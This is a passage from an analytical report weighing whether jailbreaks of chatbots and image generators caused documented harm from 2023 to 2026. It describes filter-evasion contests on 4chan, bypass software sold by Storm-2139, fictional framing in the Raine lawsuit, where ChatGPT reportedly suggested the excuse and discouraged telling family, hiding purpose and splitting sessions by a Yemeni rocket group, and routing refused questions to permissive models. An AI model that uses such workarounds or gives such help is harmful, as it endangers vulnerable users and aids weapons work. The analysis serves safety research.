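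Jailbreaking mainstream chatbots worked for a while. After late 2024, forum members complained that new methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some moved to open-weight models, which were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise scathing about AI hype, concluded that safeguards had added enough cost and trouble to keep small-scale abuse from growing. If so, the warnings of 2023 were wrong partly because companies acted on the problem. But the same forum threads show that many criminals had little use for a jailbroken chatbot, and it is difficult to say whether the safeguards or this low demand mattered more.

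### What state hackers asked for

On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had identified five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. The table summarizes the uses listed in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

| Group | Link | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools, fixing code, writing text probably meant for phishing |
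| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, coding, learning how to hide processes on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | App and web code, text probably meant for targeted phishing, learning how malware avoids detection |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on Asia-Pacific defence, understanding known flaws, simple scripts, drafting possible phishing text |
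| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Researching satellite communications and radar imaging, help with scripts |

A search engine, a translator and a junior programmer could have done most of this. OpenAI mentions no jailbreaks in its account of the five groups, and few of the requests would have needed one. For example, a spy could get the text for a phishing email by asking for a conference invitation.

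OpenAI concluded that its models offered "limited, incremental capabilities" for this kind of work, beyond what public tools without AI could already do. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes the groups as using AI as "another productivity tool" and reports that neither company had yet seen any particularly novel or unique attack techniques result from it.

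On May 30, 2024, OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts linked to several covert propaganda campaigns. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) states that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that propagandists were short of readers rather than text, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in the finding.

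OpenAI's October report had more about hacking. *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a suspected Chinese group that used ChatGPT to research software flaws, write code and prepare phishing. The group also sent OpenAI's staff phishing emails with an attachment that would have given it remote control of their computers. SC Media reported that OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before they reached company inboxes. One of the flaws the group asked about was Log4Shell, which Anthropic later used as an example of a flaw so well known that help with finding it adds nothing.

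An Iranian group called STORM-0817 asked ChatGPT for help with fixing malware and with a tool that collected the details of an Instagram user's followers. It appeared to be testing the tool on an Iranian journalist who criticised the government, according to The Washington Times (2024). This is the most worrying use in the report because it had an identifiable target, but a test isn't evidence that the journalist was harmed. The group also exposed its unfinished malware to OpenAI by pasting the code into ChatGPT.

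CyberAv3ngers, a third group in the report, has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had made headlines from late 2023 by attacking industrial controllers in places such as municipal water systems, according to MSSP Alert's *OpenAI disrupts 20 cyber campaigns using its AI models*. So at least one group with real victims had a ChatGPT account, though that alone doesn't show that ChatGPT helped with those attacks.

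Google's study of its Gemini chatbot, published in January 2025, covered far more groups. They came from more than 20 countries and included 20 from China, more than ten from Iran and nine from North Korea. They wanted help with code, information about possible targets and research on publicly known flaws, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Nation state backed groups using AI for malicious purposes* (2025).

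Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) dealt with jailbreaks directly, unlike OpenAI's February announcement. It describes government hackers' jailbreak attempts as basic and based on publicly available prompts. The hackers had little success, and IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers* reported that none of the attempts to misuse Gemini had led to a significant cyberattack. Google's analysts wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be", and TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* noted that they saw no new techniques.

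### Self-interest and blind spots

OpenAI and Google were judging their own products, and Microsoft was judging those of a company it had invested billions in. All three benefit when the public hears that hackers got little out of chatbots. They also know only about the accounts they catch. If someone drafts an email in ChatGPT and uses it to defraud a pensioner, OpenAI will probably never find out.

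The companies later published worse news, which makes their earlier, reassuring findings more believable. In November 2025, Google (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI to be more productive and were using new AI-enabled malware in live operations. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers experimenting with jailbreaks.

Security firms have the opposite bias. Hughes and colleagues point out that a vendor gains by presenting a few experiments as a major threat. Sophos and Trend Micro both sell protection against cybercrime, yet both found less criminal use of AI than press coverage had suggested. Sophos wrote that this was contrary to its expectations. Since firms with opposite interests reached much the same conclusion, self-interest alone doesn't explain it well.

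Forum studies have a different weakness, because skilled criminals may not post. The Cambridge collection covers forums that anyone could join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups and people who deal privately. Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would have turned up as a guide or a service for sale, as earlier methods did. That is convincing for small-time criminals, who often make their money by selling to one another, but less so for ransomware gangs and intelligence services, which have good reason to keep an effective method secret.

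The companies' investigations partly fill that gap, since the companies were looking for exactly such groups. Neither record would reliably catch a skilled gang that stayed off open forums and either ran its own model or disguised its requests well. There is some reason to doubt that many did, since Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* later found that criminals still depended on exploiting legitimate companies' models.

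### The test applied

No case in these studies and disclosures meets all three conditions for jailbreak-enabled harm, so none counts toward the narrow or broad total.

WormGPT, the product that came to represent the fear of jailbreaks, doesn't meet the bypass condition even on the broad reading, because it was built on GPT-J, which had no safeguards to bypass. The services that resold jailbroken models meet the condition on the narrow reading, but nobody has connected them to a documented victim. Among the state groups, STORM-0817 came closest to meeting both conditions, in the case involving a journalist, but neither the damage nor the bypass has been proven.

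The evidence supports a firmer conclusion about beginners than about experts. Europol had worried most about people with no prior knowledge, and these are the people who post on open forums and buy €100 chatbots. Researchers who watched them try to use chatbots for crime saw them mostly fail or go back to ready-made tools. For skilled groups, we know only that the companies looking for them found ordinary office work and some failed jailbreaks.

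## Harm to private people through sexual images and a suicide

The 2023 warnings about jailbreaks mostly concerned hackers, fraudsters and propagandists, but the clearest early case of harm enabled by a jailbreak was to a singer, and it came from a game on a message board.

### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, fake pornographic images of Taylor Swift went viral on X, formerly Twitter. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* reports that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to 4chan, an anonymous message board. For weeks, people there had competed daily to find wording that would get past the filters on popular AI tools that turn text into images, so that they could make sexual images of well-known women, including singers and politicians.

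4chan users tried to trick image generators including OpenAI's DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, according to PetaPixel's *Explicit AI Images of Taylor Swift Traced Back to ‘Challenge’ on 4Chan* (2024). Cristina Lopez G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said that Swift wasn't the public figure they targeted most often, and that the same thing could happen to schoolchildren.

404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* also traced the images to 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer. Microsoft added more protections to Designer about a week after the images spread, by which time 404 Media had reported on their origin.

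Some doubt remains about where the images came from. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports only that they "likely" began with the 4chan game. NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* reported that Reality Defender, a firm that detects deepfakes, was 90% confident the images came from a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, but didn't try to trace them. OpenAI said it declined requests that named a public figure, including Swift. The best evidence would be the companies' own logs, which could be used to match each picture to the prompt that produced it.

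Sexual images of Swift, made without her consent, went viral, so the harm is clear. There is also good evidence that people bypassed the generators' filters. Graphika and 404 Media both found people making such images with filtered generators, and Graphika found them competing to get past the filters.

It is harder to show that the bypass made a difference. Anyone could already download Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, and run it without a company's filters. But the 4chan users were playing a game whose goal was to beat the filters. If the filters had held, the images that spread that January would probably not have existed then. Someone might have made similar images later with another program, but harm that would otherwise have come later still counts. The Swift case is therefore the first entry in both the narrow and the broad totals.

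### Storm-2139 and the sale of unfiltered access

The 4chan users were playing a game, but other people got round the same kind of filter as a business. Microsoft calls one such network Storm-2139. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 27, 2025), Microsoft named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam as the main developers of the network's tools.

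According to Microsoft, the network collected login credentials that customers had left publicly exposed online. It used them to get into the customers' accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses run OpenAI's models. It then altered what the services would do and sold access to other people.

The lawsuit mentions both the theft and the bypass, which are separate acts. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) accuses the defendants of using "stolen customer credentials and custom-designed software". A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, also lists stolen API keys (codes that identify a paying customer's software) and "technical circumvention measures".

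The stolen keys let the network run up other people's bills, but it needed the bypass software to make the forbidden images. It could have made the images without the keys by paying for its own accounts, although Microsoft would then have found the network easier to identify and ban. According to Akin Gump, the images included non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

A court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website connected to the network. The Record reported that some members then blamed one another, while others posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. That reaction suggests that Microsoft had found the right people. But a preliminary injunction doesn't settle the facts, and this account comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in blaming criminals for images that its own service produced.

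If the account is right, the software bypassed the safeguards, and the resulting images harmed the people shown in them. People had also paid for WormGPT, which offered little that was new, so the network's sales alone are not strong evidence that the bypass made a difference. But a ready-made service saves customers from having to set up an open-weight generator, and without it some of them would probably have made fewer images or none.

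Based on Microsoft's allegations, the case therefore counts toward the broad total but not the narrow one, because Microsoft attributes the bypass to custom software rather than to a prompt.

### Grok, where a plain request was enough

The people who made the Taylor Swift images spent weeks searching for wording that worked, but two years later users of X could get sexualized pictures of almost anyone by asking for them.

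Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into X. Newswav reported that on December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. People sent Grok photos of women and children and asked it to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or change their poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, reported that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, had made separate estimates.

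The center also estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images of men, women and children over 11 days. It sampled 20,000 images and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made in total.

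With a sample that large, chance has little effect on the overall figure. The definition of "sexualized" matters more, because the category runs from bikinis to much worse. The center's estimate of 23,000 images that appeared to show children is less exact. It implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance could make the estimate a fifth too high or too low. The low end of that range is more than 18,000 images.

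Making the Grok images didn't require a jailbreak. The feature responded to "simple text prompts", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, and the report's examples are short, ordinary instructions to undress the person in the picture. Some users may have tried more elaborate prompts, but nothing suggests that they made a large share of the images. The harm is enormous, but the images don't meet the bypass condition, so they count toward neither total.

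Both totals therefore have a serious gap, because they leave out harm done with tools that had no limits to break. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9, 2026, and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14. An image made by getting round those limits on January 15 could count as jailbreak-enabled harm, but an identical image made a week earlier could not.

The contrast with the Swift case suggests that a filter some people can get around still prevents a great many sexual images. People on 4chan could get around the filters of 2024, but it took time and shared effort, whereas anyone who could type a sentence could make such an image on X. The comparison is imperfect because Grok was also built into a huge social network that displayed its output.

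### Raine v. OpenAI

Gary Marcus's prediction of a chatbot-related death did not depend on a jailbreak. In one prominent lawsuit over such a death, the sides disagree about whether a jailbreak occurred.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about his distress by late autumn. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide over several months and discouraged him from telling his family.

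According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. The lawyers write that OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They add that ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16, yet OpenAI's systems never cut the conversations off.

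These figures are the plaintiffs' own. If they are accurate, OpenAI had the kind of pattern that monitoring of accounts is supposed to catch.

A smaller part of the complaint concerns fictional framing. In March 2025, ChatGPT told Adam that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. The lawyers argue that this taught him how to get round the safeguards. When he asked a more specific question, ChatGPT at first gave him crisis resources instead of answering, but it answered after he said he was "building a character".

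The family's main argument is that OpenAI had weakened the safeguards before Adam got anywhere near them. Edelson PC gives this history of the rules for conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| Date | Rule, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Refuse outright |
| May 8, 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood" and never "change or quit the conversation", but don't encourage or enable self-harm |
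| February 12, 2025 | Self-harm is no longer "disallowed content"; take "extra care in risky situations" |

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI argued that it wasn't liable because Adam had repeatedly bypassed ChatGPT's safety mechanisms (Storyboard18, *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*, 2025). It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025).

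That figure doesn't contradict the family's account. Their lawyers say ChatGPT sometimes pointed him to help and then continued discussing the subject, so it could have pointed him to help more than 100 times and still told him things it should have withheld.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to start with the facts and to treat such cases with care. The Decoder reported that the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting only selected chats and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how often Adam gave a false reason or whether ChatGPT would have answered him without one.

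An AI company usually has a reason to play down jailbreaks of its product. Anthropic, for example, called the Fable 5 finding minor. In the Raine case, OpenAI has a reason to say there was a jailbreak, because that moves some of the responsibility from the company to the user. OpenAI's use of the word "jailbreak" therefore needs as much scrutiny as another company's denial.

If the quoted excerpts are fair, the exchange about a character meets the bypass condition even on the narrow reading. ChatGPT resisted, Adam gave a fictional reason, and ChatGPT then helped. The rule in force at the time had become vaguer, but the model had still just withheld this help. ChatGPT had suggested the excuse itself, which doesn't affect whether the condition is met but matters a great deal to the question of blame.

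Most of the other exchanges in the complaint don't look like jailbreaks. In the last conversation, Adam gave no fictional reason for his question, and ChatGPT answered while acknowledging what he was really asking. A long conversation is not in itself a jailbreak, even if the safeguards weaken as a distressed teenager keeps talking.

The case is unproven on the difference condition. The lawyers connect the exchange about a character to a suicide attempt soon afterwards, which Adam survived. But they also say ChatGPT gave detailed answers to plain requests before and after that exchange, so he could probably have got similar help without pretending. If the lawyers are right, ChatGPT contributed to his death and the jailbreak added little. If OpenAI is right that he bypassed the safeguards repeatedly, the jailbreak may have mattered more, but the evidence for that is in the sealed transcripts.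 For now, the case counts toward neither total.

A trial might settle some of this, but the case was still pending on December 1, 2026. In February, a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) included the Raine case, although the family objected, and paused the cases until a trial judge took them on.

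Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group now includes 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would spare the company the stricter standards of product liability law.

One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED that he blames philosophical conversations in which ChatGPT dwelt on suffering (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). The allegations that KQED and Focal News describe don't include any attempt to get past a safeguard.

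States have made similar complaints. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. The main accusation in the eight suits is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include assisting with or failing to discourage suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions.

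The states also allege that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to circumvent, which they treat as evidence that OpenAI's promises of safety were false. In the Raine case, OpenAI uses circumvention as a defence. The states' suits don't add to either total, because they combine harms in which a user may have got past a guardrail with others in which ChatGPT answered without any circumvention.

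## Weapon instructions in two bombings and in the biological forecasts

Press coverage of jailbreaks in 2023 often used bomb-making instructions as an example. People feared that a chatbot would teach a beginner what only a trained person knew. Two men in the United States consulted chatbots before setting off explosions in 2025, but nothing police or prosecutors have published suggests that either needed a jailbreak.

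### The Las Vegas Cybertruck

On January 1, 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fuel and fireworks exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old Army Green Beret, had shot himself inside it moments earlier. *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (Catalini, 2025) reported minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. In a later report, police counted six injured, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion*.

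Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT his questions on December 27, the day before he rented the truck. He asked about explosive rifle targets and how to set them off, about ammunition, and about where he could legally buy guns and fireworks along his route.

A Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT for *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). ChatGPT answered 21 in detail, in less than eight minutes altogether, and refused one about ammunition. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) also reported that ChatGPT still answered the questions.

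Repeating the questions suggests that Livelsberger could get nearly everything he wanted just by asking. It can't show exactly which answers he got, because ChatGPT's answers vary and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. He may have reworded the one question that ChatGPT refused to answer for the reporter, but there is no public evidence that he did.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Review-Journal that a model should "shut down" some of what he asked. If she is right, a safeguard failed without anyone bypassing it, so the case doesn't meet the bypass condition.

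People disagreed about how much ChatGPT had helped. Kevin McMahill, the Las Vegas sheriff, called the use of AI a "game-changer". OpenAI replied that the information was already public and that ChatGPT had also warned against illegal activity. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, agreed that Livelsberger could have found all of it elsewhere. David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University said a search engine would have left him to sort through the results himself. ChatGPT did save him that work, but probably only hours of it, and he asked his questions five days before the explosion.

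He may not have used the answers. Officials weren't sure what set off the explosion, and one possibility was the flash from the shot with which he killed himself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 886* expresses doubt that the case met the database's own "but-for" standard, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI system. The database included the case because it was one of the first prominent ones of its kind.

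The Las Vegas explosion therefore counts toward neither total. More evidence may exist, but the Defense Department classified Livelsberger's manifesto on January 9, which ended the local investigation and gave federal authorities control of the case.

### The Palm Springs clinic

The second bombing did far more damage. On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and scattered debris across 250 yards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025). Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz reported in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) that the blast gutted the clinic but damaged no embryos.

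The evidence about AI comes from the case against Daniel Park, 32, whom prosecutors accused of supplying Bartkus with 270 pounds of a chemical used to make explosives. Three days before Park arrived on January 25 for a two-week stay, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions, according to the US Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) adds that the conversation centred on how to make the blast as strong as possible.

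Prosecutors did not name the chatbot or mention any refusal by it, nor did they mention a false reason or any other attempt to get past its safeguards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* describes both men using the chatbot, but the Justice Department attributes the January research to Bartkus alone.

Bartkus was trying to make a bomb stronger, so his questions were more worrying than most of Livelsberger's. But he had other sources of help. Law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that he was skilled at assembling explosive devices, and he had built rockets for years. Park allegedly had a recipe similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The two men also had almost four months between the chat and the attack, and they spent part of that time experimenting in Bartkus's garage.

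The chatbot may have improved the bomb, but investigators would need to compare its answers with the finished device to establish that. Park died in federal custody in June 2025, so no court will test the evidence by trying him. The bomb certainly caused damage, but there is no evidence that anyone bypassed the chatbot's safeguards, and the case counts toward neither total.

### Later cases and a government test

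More reports of this kind followed. Tech Against Terrorism, which studies how terrorists use the internet, found that a group aligned with Al Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). If correct, this is the most serious of the later cases. However, using ChatGPT for research is not in itself a jailbreak, and the finding does not show whether the group could have managed without ChatGPT.

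Less is known about two other cases. Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August 2026 over a suspected plan to attack a school and alleged that he had used AI in the planning. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) notes that most details remained secret. In November, a police raid on a "doomsday prepper" led to the evacuation of 80 properties, which Talker News covered under the headline *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026). Neither case can be judged against the 2023 predictions without knowing what the chatbot was asked and how it answered.

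Tests give much clearer evidence that the safeguards could still fail. In May 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and got all four to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, according to Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026). Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reported that they needed less than half a day.

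A Mother Jones reporter had a similar experience in April 2026 while pretending to plan a mass shooting. ChatGPT resisted at first but gave extensive advice within about 20 minutes, after the reporter pushed.

These tests resemble Europol's workshops of 2023. They show that the vulnerability remained after three years of work on safeguards, but investigators and journalists were the ones exploiting it, so nobody was hurt. The tests don't show whether the plans would have worked, or how much better they were than plans made with a search engine.

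### Engineers who already had the hardware

The most complete evidence of people using a chatbot for weapons work involves professionals rather than beginners. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases, people used Claude to develop weapons software or specifications, and in the other two they used it for procurement or intelligence.

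The Yemeni case came closest to causing harm. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. The group ran several copies at once and gave them separate jobs, such as writing code and reviewing it.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single conversation revealed its purpose. Hiding the purpose to get help that Claude would otherwise refuse is a jailbreak even in the narrow sense of the word.

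The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, because within hours it was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Claude's help probably saved the group time, but no damage is documented, so the case doesn't count as harm that arrived. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

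In one of the Russian cases, a small team, probably freelancers, worked on a swarm of attack drones. They designed the system to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

One Chinese user built software for choosing which air defences to attack first and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, while claiming to work for a US defence manufacturer.

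In the second Russian case, a procurement manager looked for ways to get European goods to Russian customers through third countries. The case involved no weapons design. Anthropic found it especially hard to detect because each request, such as a price enquiry or a tender document, looked ordinary. The third Chinese user compiled public information about microwave weapons and their suppliers.

Anthropic didn't connect any of the six cases to a victim. The cases do suggest that the 2023 warnings focused too narrowly on people with no prior knowledge. These users already had expertise and, in some cases, hardware, and Claude did additional work for them. That may help more than a recipe helps a beginner, who still has to build the weapon.

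Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) similarly reports that, in some of its military and intelligence tests, models did work that had previously required scarce, highly trained experts. Anthropic has since added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

### What trials found about biological weapons

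Among the harms debated in 2023, a chatbot's help could matter most with biological weapons. Amodei warned that models might supply the "missing pieces" by some point between July 2025 and July 2026. Researchers have tested how much models help by comparing people given a chatbot with people who have only the internet.

The first trials tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), working for RAND, an American research organisation, had 12 teams of three each write a plan over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans, but with so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

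OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists had a special version that didn't refuse their questions, so their small gain is a rough estimate of how much a perfect jailbreak of GPT-4 would have helped someone.

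Later models did better on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested novices on difficult problems relevant to biosecurity and allowed them up to 13 hours in some cases. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

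Laboratory work is a harder test because it also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the process of making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

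The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that using a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped substantially or hindered slightly.

The trials suggest that by 2025 chatbots had become much better at answering novices' questions but had not yet made many novices competent in the laboratory. That falls short of Amodei's warning about "missing pieces", at least for beginners. But the laboratory trial took place at the very start of the period his forecast covered, and companies had released much stronger models by the end of it.

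### Why the companies tightened their safeguards in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI acted without waiting for a trial to show that their models were dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes this as a precaution, taken because the model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer rule out the risk.

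One of those results came from a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The trial tested planning, as RAND's did, so it can't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as highly capable in biology and added stronger safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

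Anthropic's September 2026 report describes Opus 4 as "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting sophisticated users with dangerous biological research. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier caution, because the 2025 safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic no longer gives the same assurance about sophisticated users of its current models, and it has restricted a much wider range of biology questions on Fable 5.

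### Five biology cases and the question of intent

The same report includes five biology cases. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries.

| Research | How far Claude helped |
|---|---|
| Changing the chikungunya virus | A classifier blocked the grant application; Claude later helped to edit research documents |
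| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Two weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Claude helped largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins | Claude helped largely unimpeded, including with progress reports |

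The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks or months of pain and fever. The applicants proposed "gain-of-function" research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, in this case the virus's ability to spread and evade immunity.

Such research can help with vaccines and treatments but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though its classifier had blocked every exchange.

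It found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities.

The operator also built a system that sent biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would have refused them. Claude wrote much of the code, after the operator described the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Getting around the bans meets the bypass condition on the broad reading, but sending a question to another company's model isn't a jailbreak if that model answers without a workaround. Claude's filter worked as Anthropic designed it, but the researchers could still look for the same help elsewhere.

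The bird flu case is better evidence that safeguards can limit uplift. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the riskiest work. The researcher therefore used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged incapable of expert-level biology.

News coverage made the safeguards sound more successful than they were. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, both described the cases as blocked. Anthropic did ban accounts in these cases, but only after Claude had written the orthopoxvirus application and done much of the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic's classifier allowed those requests because it was designed to guard against known weapons, and the requests didn't match any of them.

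Anthropic also did not establish that anyone was trying to build a weapon, and wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". The stated aim of the orthopoxvirus project was to weaken a virus, and the venom project aimed to develop painkillers and antidepressants. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague, which looks suspicious but could also reflect ordinary secrecy in a national research programme.

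Scientists in a weapons programme might not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A chatbot company sees even less of such a programme than the people working in it do.

Anthropic also hand-picked the five cases. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026), so it had reason to look vigilant. But if it had only wanted to look good, it would probably have left out the cases in which its own filter let the work through.

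John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that AI companies were making such judgments without "any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Anthropic's answer is to verify who its users are and offer the most sensitive capabilities only to those it trusts. That could work better than inferring intent from a request, though it would give the company more power to decide which scientists get help.

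None of the five cases involves documented damage, so none counts toward either total.

### No known attack, but not no risk

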